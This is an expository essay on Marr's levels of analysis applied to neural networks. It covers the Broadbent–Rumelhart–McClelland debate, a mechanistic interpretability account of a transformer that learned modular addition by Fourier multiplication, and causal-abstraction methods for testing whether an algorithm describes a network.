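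The model stores its memories as changes to the weights of one shared set of connections. After many similar examples, the weights mostly reflect what the examples have in common, and the network responds as if it had stored a prototype. It can still preserve some details of particular examples.

Older psychological models used larger pieces. In John Morton's 1969 logogen model, each detector, called a logogen, responds to a particular word. In the distributed model, many units help recognise each word, and each of them also helps recognise other words.

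The British psychologist Donald Broadbent commented on the model in *A question of levels* (1985). Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, report that he accepted that memory is probably distributed but thought psychological experiments had no bearing on the matter. By their account, he placed the question at the implementational level and psychology at the computational level. McClamrock instead describes Broadbent as claiming the algorithmic level for traditional psychological models. In both accounts, Broadbent puts the neural network at the implementational level.

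Rumelhart and McClelland reply that Broadbent has left out Marr's algorithmic level, which covers representations and the procedures that use them. Their model specifies both: memory represents information as patterns of activation, and the model describes how it is stored and retrieved. The logogen model also describes representations and a procedure, so the two models answer the same kind of question and compete with each other, whatever the size of their parts.

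Broadbent had also argued that distributed and local systems are equivalent, since a system with separate stores can compute anything a distributed system can. Rumelhart and McClelland reply that two programs can sort the same list into the same order but take very different amounts of time. To sort 1,000 items, a method that compares every pair makes 499,500 comparisons, while a good method needs about 10,000. The programs are equivalent at the computational level but use different algorithms.

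Psychologists measure how long people take, what mistakes they make, and how they cope with noise or a heavy memory load. According to Rumelhart and McClelland, these are mainly measurements of the algorithm, so psychological evidence can help decide between their model and Morton's. They also think facts about the brain are relevant. An algorithm that had to store more separate events than the brain has synapses would be a poor theory of human memory.

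This is a good reply to Broadbent's classification. A model made of many small units need not be an implementation of something else, and the equations above do not mention cells or chemicals. The reply doesn't show that the model is correct, and Rumelhart and McClelland say that the model's worth will depend on how well it explains the facts about memory.

### Pascal, assembler and Newton

Rumelhart and McClelland reject Broadbent's use of Marr, but they think he is partly right that the two models are at different levels. They consider two analogies for the difference.

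Many of their colleagues compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the distributed model to the assembly code that a compiler translates the program into. Someone who accepts this analogy can agree that the distributed model is true and still ask why psychologists should bother with it, when the Pascal version is a shorter description of the same thing.

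Rumelhart and McClelland point out that the Pascal and assembly programs match only because the compiler made one from the other. Most possible assembly programs are not the output of any Pascal program, so a program written directly in assembly might have no exact Pascal counterpart. Evolution and learning did not compile a theory of logogens into neurons, so there is no reason to expect an exact match in psychology either.

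Their point needs a qualification. Pascal can simulate a processor one instruction at a time, so a Pascal program can reproduce the behaviour of any assembly program. But a program that tracked every instruction would be as detailed as the assembly code. Their argument shows only that nothing guarantees a description that is both exact and coarser, which is the kind their colleagues wanted.

They prefer to compare the logogen model to Newton's mechanics and their own model to quantum field theory, an analogy they credit to Paul Smolensky. Newton's theory treats a ball as a single object and ignores most of what goes on inside it. It is easier to use and gives the same predictions over a wide range of cases. In other cases it fails, and physicists need the finer theory, which also lets them understand when the coarser one will fail.

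Rumelhart and McClelland's example of such a failure is counting the logogens for a word. Recognising a word is easier after a recent encounter with it, but the benefit can depend on whether the person heard or read it, and even on the format. Defenders of the logogen model could explain this by adding more logogens for each word, but they then had to decide whether a word had one, two or three. In a distributed model, the patterns for the spoken and the printed word can overlap to any degree, so no one has to choose a whole number. Rumelhart and McClelland write that there is no problem with "the functional equivalent of half a logogen".

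In both analogies the models differ in grain, but the coarser model is exact in only one of them. Pascal describes the behaviour of its compiled program exactly, whereas Newton's mechanics only approximates the behaviour of particles. This explains how Rumelhart and McClelland can say both that the models compete and that they are at different levels. A logogen model competes with theirs if it is offered as the actual algorithm, but not if it is offered only as an approximation to that algorithm. Neither analogy implies that the distributed model is at the implementational level.

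Rumelhart and McClelland's 1985 analogy with physics is incomplete. Physicists can calculate when Newton's theory will go wrong, but Rumelhart and McClelland give only an example of where the logogen model goes wrong, not a general rule for predicting when it will.

In discussing idealisation, McClamrock doubts that there is a general answer to how close a coarse description has to be. A machine that adds correctly except on enormous numbers is an adder for nearly every purpose, but one that makes errors above 7 is not. He says we can still criticise a description of any grain for being too coarse to approximate what the system really does, or for being so detailed that it misses or buries an important generalisation.

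Rumelhart and McClelland conclude that psychologists may have to consider "many sublevels of analysis within the algorithmic level". These sublevels differ in the size of their pieces. A coarse theory treats a word or a concept as a single unit, while a finer one treats it as a pattern over many units. In the terms used here, the sublevels are different grains, and calling them levels of analysis risks repeating the mistake that Rumelhart and McClelland had just criticised in Broadbent.

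McClamrock sees "no point in fighting" over whose model is really the algorithmic one. If algorithms can be nested, a neural network could carry out the basic operations of a more traditional model, and both descriptions would be algorithmic. This removes Broadbent's reason for dismissing the finer model, but showing that a particular pair of models fits together still requires evidence that the coarse model describes what the fine one does.

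The word "level" kept both uses after the exchange. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky places networks of this kind at a "level of analysis" between models that manipulate symbols and models of neurons, on the grounds that the numbers in such a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. This ranks the models by the content of their representations. By Marr's criterion, a symbolic model and a network model can both be algorithmic, however fine their features.

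A more recent paper, *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models*, uses Marr's levels in a way that avoids Broadbent's choice. It treats interactive activation, a kind of network that McClelland and Rumelhart had used to model word perception before their work on distributed memory, as a theory at several of Marr's levels at once. At the computational level, the network performs Bayesian inference, or an approximation to it, by combining prior expectations with new evidence. At the algorithmic level, the theory describes the procedure the network follows. The units are the same size in both descriptions.

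## One small network described at several sizes and all three levels

Researchers can read the answer to every question in the eight-digit adder's table from its plans, but for a trained network they have to work out the answers from its weights and activations. The classic early example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113.

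Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network's input is the three tokens a, b and "=". Each number from 0 to 112 has its own token, so there are no digits to carry, and nothing in the input indicates that 38 comes after 37. At the "=", the network produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, a residual stream with 128 entries, and about 227,000 weights.

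Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues call the network's algorithm Fourier multiplication. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to the start. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the algorithm needs no separate step for taking the remainder.

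1. For a handful of frequencies, the embedding layer converts $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output matrices compute

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

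4. The output matrices also add up these cosines over all the frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes scoring as checking, for each $c$, whether turning back by $c$ undoes the rotation for $a+b$. Scoring is easy for a network because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each answer, so fixed weights can store them. Combining $a$ and $b$ is harder because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

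For 100 + 50 with $k = 1$, the number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, or 117.9 after a full turn, which is the position of 37. The identities give a cosine of −0.468 and a sine of 0.884 for the sum. These are also the cosine and sine of 37's angle, so the score for 37 is (−0.468)² + 0.884² = 1.

The neighbouring answer, 38, is 3.2 degrees further round and scores about 0.998. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so it would have to multiply these scores by about 3,000 to make 37 a hundred times as probable as 38. At another frequency, a different answer scores almost as high as 37. At $k = 14$, 38 falls to 0.712, but 45 scores 0.998, because it is 14 × 8 = 112 steps further round the circle, one short of a full turn.

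A wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores low at another, so adding several cosines separates the right answer from the rest. The trained network uses $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores for 100 + 50 with all five frequencies weighted equally, which is only roughly true of the network.

| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
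|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, each 16 places from the right answer, 37. The right answer's lead has grown from 0.0015 to about 2.4, and doubling the scores is now enough to make 37 a hundred times as probable as any wrong answer.

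### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network's loss, a measure of its errors, was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on pairs outside the training set. The loss is 0 if the network always gives the right answer a probability of 1, and about 4.7 if it gives all 113 answers equal probability.

They first found that the network's weights and activations were full of waves. The embedding layer has appreciable weight at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and the rest of the network makes significant use of five of those. They then examined the matrix that leads from the neurons to the scores. If the algorithm is right, this matrix should depend on just ten quantities from the MLP, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Ten directions reproduce the matrix with an error under 0.55 per cent of its size. Along each direction, the predicted wave in $a+b$ explains between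 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activations across inputs. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores.

A close fit does not by itself identify the procedure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted the trigonometric terms of Fourier multiplication to artificial data that followed a different procedure for the same task, and the terms still explained 81 per cent of the variance.

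Interventions are stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the MLP's activations that lies along the ten directions, the loss halved to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed only that part, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, but removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. If the explanation had left out an important part of the computation, removing those other frequencies would have raised the loss.

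Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights also used Fourier multiplication, each with its own three or four frequencies. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings can learn other procedures for this task.

### From the MLP to a single neuron

The attention heads do part of the multiplying, because in this network the attention weight that scales a head's copied information is a wave in $a$ and $b$. In two of the four heads, the copied information has the same frequency as the attention weight, so the head's output contains products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. The other two heads seem only to strengthen the waves from the embedding layer. The step that combines $a$ and $b$ therefore takes place in two kinds of component.

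For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP, a formula containing only sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explains over 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 activations with the values from these formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent. These neurons fall into five clusters, one for each frequency. The cluster for $k = 14$ has 44 neurons, and their connections to the scores have appreciable components only at the sine and cosine of that frequency.

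These formulas describe what each neuron produces, but not how neurons that add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero produce the cosine of a sum. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues left this part of the MLP's computation unexplained.

Two studies of simpler networks supply a likely answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 neurons and no attention to add modulo 23. Each neuron again settled on one frequency, with a phase $\phi$, which is the amount by which the neuron's wave is shifted. To simplify the mathematics, they analysed neurons that square their input. Such a neuron's contribution to the score for $c$ is proportional to

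$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\phi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\phi)\right].$$

The first term in the square brackets is highest at the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase. For example, four neurons could have the same frequency and phases of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. In the first noise term, the shifts are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the four contributions add up to zero. In the second, the shifts are 0, 180, 360 and 540 degrees, and the contributions cancel again. The right answer's term does not depend on the phase, so its sum over the four neurons is four times one neuron's contribution.

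He and colleagues found that the phases within each cluster of their trained networks were spread almost evenly. They had trained the networks with neurons that turn negative totals into zero, and they tested whether squaring was a fair substitute by swapping in other functions after training. With squaring or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With a function that leaves the total unchanged, it fell to 4.1 per cent, about what guessing among 23 answers would give.

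Yip and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers that add modulo 59 and always attend equally to both numbers. They treat the cluster's sum as an estimate of the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and its phase fixes where the rectangle stands. In the network they studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true area by 3 to 5 per cent.

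Neither study examined Nanda and colleagues' network, in which the attention weights vary with the input and do some of the multiplication. The cancellation of phases therefore remains a well-supported hypothesis about that network's clusters.

### A grid of sizes and questions

The table applies Marr's three questions to the whole network, the MLP, the cluster for $k = 14$ and a single neuron in that cluster.

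| Part | What it computes, and why | By what steps | What carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | The sum of two numbers modulo 113; the only "why" is that the training task requires it | It turns the numbers into angles, adds the angles, and scores each answer at five frequencies | The embedding layer, four heads, the MLP and the output matrices |
| MLP | The cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$ at five frequencies, because the output matrices need them to score the answers | It handles each frequency separately | 512 neurons, 433 of them in five clusters |
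| Cluster for $k=14$ | The cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$ at $k=14$, because the other four frequencies separate the answers less well on their own | Probably by adding neurons with different phases, so that the noise cancels | 44 neurons and their weights |
| Single neuron | Roughly a sum of waves, and products of two waves, at one frequency; it has a purpose only within its cluster | Empty: one weighted sum, with negative totals turned into zero | 128 input weights, 128 output weights and a constant |

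The single neuron's algorithmic cell is empty for the same reason as the NAND gate's. The grid also leaves out 79 neurons, which the single-frequency formulas fit less well. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) gave the first account of these results. Nanda later commented on it that even this model has details they did not fully understand.

The parts get smaller down each column, but the question stays the same. The first column describes what each part computes, starting with "it adds modulo 113" and continuing with five frequencies, then one frequency, then one neuron's share of that frequency. The whole MLP can likewise be described in increasing detail, as one layer, then five clusters, then individual neurons.

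Each row covers one part of the network, with a different question about that part in each column. The third row, for example, describes what the same 44 neurons compute together, how their separate contributions add up to that result, and which weights are involved.

Nanda et al. described most of the MLP neuron by neuron, but this did not explain how the layer computes the cosine of a sum. Yip et al. and He et al. made progress on that question by asking how the neurons in a cluster work together, without looking at anything smaller than a neuron. The architecture does not specify the clusters, so finding them depended on knowing what the neurons compute, as McClamrock would expect.

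The answers in a row can also change separately. A network with different starting weights can carry out Fourier multiplication at other frequencies, which changes the last column but not the algorithm. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports similar algorithms in transformers whose weights can take only two or three values, although the extra noise made them harder to interpret.

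The algorithm can also change while the network's performance stays the same. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training pairs, the loss barely moved on either the training pairs or the others. Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the five frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. The loss with the frequencies removed rose steadily over this period, so the network was relying less on memorised answers and more on Fourier multiplication. Its accuracy did not reflect this change until it jumped at about 10,000 passes.

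### Why the "why" is thin

Marr explained why a cash register adds by pointing to the rules of shopping. Addition modulo 12 similarly suits clocks because hours repeat, but nothing outside the experiment calls for addition modulo 113. The network learned this task because the researchers chose it and trained the network to do it, so the top cell of the first column contains little about "why".

The question has better answers for the parts inside the network, because the rest of the network can provide the context that the shop provided. The output matrices can only take weighted sums of their inputs, so the MLP has to supply the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$. Each cluster is useful because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one.

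Another question is why training produced waves at all. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) describes an earlier proof that, in a simplified network, waves give the right answer the largest possible lead over the wrong answers. The proof requires at least $4(p-1)$ neurons for addition modulo $p$, or 448 when $p = 113$. Memana shows that a single neuron trained alone on the task need not settle on one frequency, so training one neuron does not always produce the pattern in the bottom row.

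According to He and colleagues, a neuron's final frequency in their networks depends on its random starting weights. Several frequencies grow together, and the one that comes to dominate tends to have started out large, with well-matched input and output phases. This explains how a neuron came to have frequency 14, but it doesn't show that 14 suits the task better than other frequencies. The other trained networks did just as well with different ones.

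Some researchers apply Marr's levels to the learning process instead of the trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes one such analysis of a game-playing system, in which the computational level is the task of maximising reward and the algorithmic level is the training procedure. For the adding network, the corresponding task would be to answer the training pairs correctly with small weights, since the training procedure penalised large ones. The network could answer them correctly by memorising the pairs or by learning to add, but memorising takes larger weights. This gives a reason why the network learned to add, which the task of addition modulo 113 does not provide by itself. Nanda and colleagues found that the late jump in accuracy did not happen when they trained the network without the penalty on large weights or a substitute for it.

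## The view that an algorithm is a coarse description of the network

Each step up Marr's levels leaves out detail about the adding network. "It adds by rotation" omits nearly everything about the 227,000 weights, and "it adds modulo 113" omits the rotation too. Moving to a coarser grain also leaves out detail, so Marr's levels might be three positions on a single scale of grain. In that case, the two choices McClamrock separated in describing a network would be the same choice.

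### Marr's levels as successive groupings

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on whether AI systems could be conscious, defends this view. It compares theories of consciousness by how much detail about a system each theory counts as relevant, using Marr's levels as a starting scale.

To coarse-grain a system is to redescribe it by grouping together states that do not differ in some chosen respect. Someone who reports only the temperature and pressure of a gas puts countless arrangements of molecules into one group. Chandaria and colleagues treat Marr's levels in the same way, using the example of sorting a list of names. A MacBook running Python, a PC running C++ and a person with index cards can all carry out bubble sort, a procedure that keeps swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Grouping the three together leaves only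 the procedure. Bubble sort, merge sort and quick sort all put the names in order, and grouping these together leaves only the function. The two steps are maps between sets of states:

$$S_{\text{impl}} \xrightarrow{\;g\;} S_{\text{alg}} \xrightarrow{\;h\;} S_{\text{comp}}$$

The map $g$ takes each implementational state to the algorithmic state it realises, and $h$ takes each algorithmic state to the function it serves. Both maps are many-to-one. The argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

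1. To coarse-grain is to group together things that do not differ in a chosen respect, and to describe only the groups.
2. The full details of an implementation fix which algorithm it runs, and many implementations run the same algorithm. Each algorithm therefore corresponds to a group of implementations.
3. An algorithm fixes which function the system computes, and many algorithms compute the same function. Each function therefore corresponds to a group of algorithms.
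4. A description of groups differs from a description of their members only in grain.
5. Each step up through Marr's levels is therefore a step to a coarser grain.

With few assumptions, the account explains why one algorithm can run on different hardware, since a group can include different physical states. It also explains why a simulated calculator really adds but a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. A simulation keeps the coarse pattern but not the material, and adding depends only on the pattern. The account fits McClamrock's concession that a task and a procedure for it differ in grain.

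"Grain" has come to mean more than the size of the parts. A description can be coarse because it divides the network into large parts, or because it ignores differences between the states of a part. For example, recording a neuron as "on" or "off" is coarser than recording its activation as a number, although the part is a single neuron in both cases.

The sorting example groups different machines that run a known procedure. An interpretability researcher has one network and does not know which procedure it runs, so she needs to group the network's states and have a way to tell a correct grouping from a wrong one.

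### Matching interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) gives an exact condition for an algorithm to be a coarse description of a network. It points out that in one sense people already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since they can write down all its weights, but they lack a simple algorithm that is faithful to those facts. It places such an algorithm at Marr's algorithmic level.

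A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each neuron, and its weights determine the rules. A proposed algorithm is another causal model with far fewer variables.

An alignment connects the two. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, and it states which activations of that group count as which value of the variable. Neurons that belong to no group drop out of the description. The alignment provides a map $\tau$, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

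$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)} .$$

Here $N_i$ is the state the network reaches after intervention $i$, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the state the algorithm reaches after the matching intervention. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Each operation makes a description coarser, so experiments can test the claim that the algorithm is a coarse description of the network.

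### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher thinks it adds $a$ and $b$ first. Her model of the algorithm has one intermediate variable, $S = a + b$, and outputs $S + c$. She thinks a certain group of neurons encodes $S$.

She can test this with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where a causal model predicts the result. She patches her group of neurons from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). The same swap in the causal model changes $S$ from 3 to 9, so the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12. The network would still answer 6 if the neurons played no role, and 15 if they carried the finished total.

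An answer of 12 would rule out both possibilities, but it would not show that the neurons carry $a + b$. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping in any two of them raises the total by six. A run on (2, 6, 9) would be a better source for the swap.

| Sum the neurons carry | Prediction after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Prediction after a swap from (2, 6, 9) |
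|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 9 + 3 = 12 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| $b + c$ | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| $a + c$ | 10 + 2 = 12 | 11 + 2 = 13 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues test a small network whose weights they set by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes, with three possible kinds of shape, and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. There are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of inputs for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both. Their code confirms that the network and the algorithm always agree.

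### What the groups leave out

Chandaria and colleagues take the computational level to be the mapping from inputs to outputs, which they equate with observable behaviour. This leaves out Marr's question of why the system computes that mapping, which grouping the system's states cannot answer.

The network described earlier subtracts if its numbers stand for themselves and divides if they stand for logarithms. Two copies of it, one used each way, go through exactly the same states. Coarse-graining cannot separate identical states, so every coarse-graining gives the two copies the same description, even though one subtracts and the other divides. The third premise, that an algorithm fixes the function, therefore holds only if "function" means a mapping between uninterpreted numbers.

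A defender could group the states of a wider system, one that includes the shop as well as the cash register, or whatever supplies the numbers as well as the network. The two copies would then belong to different systems and could have different descriptions. This deals with the copies, but it doesn't explain why a function suits its task. Grouping the states of a shop whose register multiplied would describe that shop just as accurately. To say that the register has the wrong function, we have to compare what it does with the rules shoppers accept, and grouping states doesn't establish those rules as the standard. Chandaria and colleagues include the environment when they extend Marr's scheme to five levels, but they put it at the fine-grained end, under implementation, whereas Marr's "why" belongs at the top.

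Another defence is to drop the "why" from the computational level, as some philosophers do when they read Marr. The coarse-graining account then covers the rest of that level. This would lose little for the network that adds modulo 113, because the experimenters chose its task, but the account of the cash register would lose its main point.

### Sorting at three grains

Causal abstraction has a different difficulty in separating algorithm from implementation, because the same relation can also hold between two algorithms. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with bubble sort. Given the list (3, 2, 1), bubble sort compares 3 with 2 and swaps them, then does the same with 3 and 1, which leaves (2, 1, 3) after one pass. The next pass produces (1, 2, 3).

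Their most detailed model has a variable for each comparison, for each number as it moves along the list, and for each place in the list after each pass. Dropping the comparisons and the moving numbers gives a model that goes from (3, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 3) to (1, 2, 3). Merging the passes and keeping only their final result gives a model that goes straight from (3, 2, 1) to (1, 2, 3).

Each of these models is a coarser version of the one before. By Marr's criterion, the step from comparisons to passes stays within the algorithmic level, since both models describe how the list gets sorted. The step to the final list reaches the computational level, because the last model specifies only that the list gets sorted. Geiger and colleagues also mention a pair at the boundary below the algorithmic level, a computer's bits of memory and the assembly code that the hardware runs. The relation is the same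 in all these cases, so we cannot use it to identify which steps cross from one of Marr's levels to another.

The network that adds three numbers raises a related problem. Suppose one of the researcher's neurons carries $a$, another carries $b$, and the output layer adds all three numbers at once. Swapping both neurons from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the model with $S$ predicts, and the model is also right for every other swap of the pair. The alignment maps (4, 5), (3, 6) and (2, 7) to the same value, $S = 9$. The model is therefore a correct abstraction of a network that never computes $a + b$ as a separate step. The model correctly represents the output as depending on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum, but the network does not follow the model's order of steps.

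Defenders of this view can accept that Marr's levels are points on a continuous scale. Chandaria and colleagues say that coarse-graining is continuous and that one can always insert another level between two others. This position is consistent, and Rumelhart and McClelland's many sublevels would fit on the same scale. But if a description can become coarser and still be algorithmic, something other than its coarseness must determine where the algorithmic level begins and ends.

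A small network from Geiger and colleagues suggests that what makes a description an algorithm is partly what its variables represent. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if both are 1. Between the inputs and the output are two neurons, whose activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) gives activations of 0.94 and −0.34, and (0, 1) gives 0.34 and 0.94, so neither neuron represents either input on its own. Rotating the activations back gives two variables that equal the inputs exactly. The rest of the network can then be described simply as adding these variables and checking whether the total is 2.

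The rotation replaces two variables with two new ones and is fully reversible. Geiger and colleagues call it a bijective translation and say that it keeps the same level of granularity. Yet the new description comes much closer to an algorithm, because its variables stand for something.

This counts against the claim that the step from implementation to algorithm is only a change of grain. A defender can still say that the rotation only prepares for the abstraction, which happens afterwards, when values are merged. Geiger and colleagues work in this order with trained networks. They use distributed alignment search to learn a rotation of a layer's activations, then test whether the algorithm abstracts the rotated network. The view, slightly amended, is then that an algorithm is a coarse description of the network after a suitable change of variables.

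### Groupings that are not algorithms

Most ways of grouping a network's states don't produce an algorithm. In the simplest example from Geiger and colleagues, a variable X is 0 or 1, and a variable Y is always X + 2. If both values of X get the same label, the coarse description no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3.

Other groupings seem correct until someone intervenes on the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One neuron holds $x_1 - x_2$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for $x_2 - x_1$, and a third holds $x_1 + x_2$. The output is half the sum of these three values. For the input (3, 1), the neurons hold 2, 0 and 4, so the output is 3.

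Describing the network as checking which number is larger and passing it on gives the right answer for every input but gets the procedure wrong. In this description, the first two neurons carry a single yes-or-no value, "$x_1$ is larger". Geiger and colleagues present it as a successful abstraction, but it does not meet their own definition. The first number is larger in both (3, 1) and (9, 2), so replacing the first two neurons' values in the (3, 1) run with those from the (9, 2) run should not change the output. The replacement sets those neurons to 7 and 0, and the output rises from 3 to (7 + 0 + 4)/2 = 5.5. The output changes because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the yes-or-no value leaves out.

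Someone who holds the coarse-graining view can define an algorithm as a grouping that passes the test of matching interventions, so not every grouping has to count as one. The example shows that this test can reject a plausible account.

Groupings that explain almost nothing also pass the test. For example, one can merge all the neurons in each layer of any network into one variable whose value is the list of their activations. The merged model matches the network under every intervention on whole layers because it does the same arithmetic, but from it we learn only that each layer acts on the one before. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* similarly argues that, without some interpretation of a trained network, the only algorithm one can name is the forward pass, the computation from input to output that the network's code already specifies. An algorithm in Marr's sense needs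 an account of what its variables represent, and a grouping can pass the test without one.

Chandaria and colleagues agree that coarse-graining alone "privileges no particular set" of levels. They add that a level counts only if some serious theory holds that consciousness depends on it and the next coarser level cannot express the properties in that theory. These conditions are a sensible way to organise theories of consciousness, but they select levels by what people want to explain, which grain does not determine.

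*Software in the natural world* (2024) offers a criterion that depends less on anyone's purposes. It starts from a system's ε-machine, a model that groups together histories of the system if they lead to the same predictions about its future. It then keeps only the coarser versions of that model that are strongly lumpable, which means roughly that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next group, without knowing which member of the group the system is in. The paper argues that these groupings reveal which levels of a system are running which software. The criterion greatly reduces the number of candidate descriptions, but it still leaves a hierarchy of levels and does not determine what the states at any level represent.

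### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Once the view allows a change of variables, much depends on which changes it permits. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens when the changes aren't restricted to rotations.

In their set-up, a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, turns the activations $h$ of a layer into the same number of new variables. The researcher replaces some of those variables with their values from another run and converts the result back:

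$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\ \text{with the chosen variables replaced}\big)$$

The network then continues from $h'$. Training adjusts $\phi$, with the network's own weights fixed, so that the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a map with a perfect match exists for any network and any algorithm for the task, on five conditions:

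- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, there are some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable, but acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

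The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why the result holds. Suppose $\phi$ puts $S$ into one variable and uses the others to record which input the network received, which is possible because each input produces different activations. Swapping $S = 9$ into the run on (1, 2, 3) then creates a combination that no input produces, since $S$ is 9 but the other variables identify an input whose first two numbers add up to 3. The network's ordinary runs do not constrain which activations the inverse map assigns to this combination, so it can assign ones that make the later layers output 12. With a suitable assignment for every such combination, $\phi$ can make all the model's predictions correct. The same construction works for a model that adds $b$ and $c$ first. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

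The proof shows only that such a map exists, so they also tested whether training could find one. They compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best ones to assign to each variable. The linear map is a rotation, or a rotation combined with a reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which they could make more or less complex.

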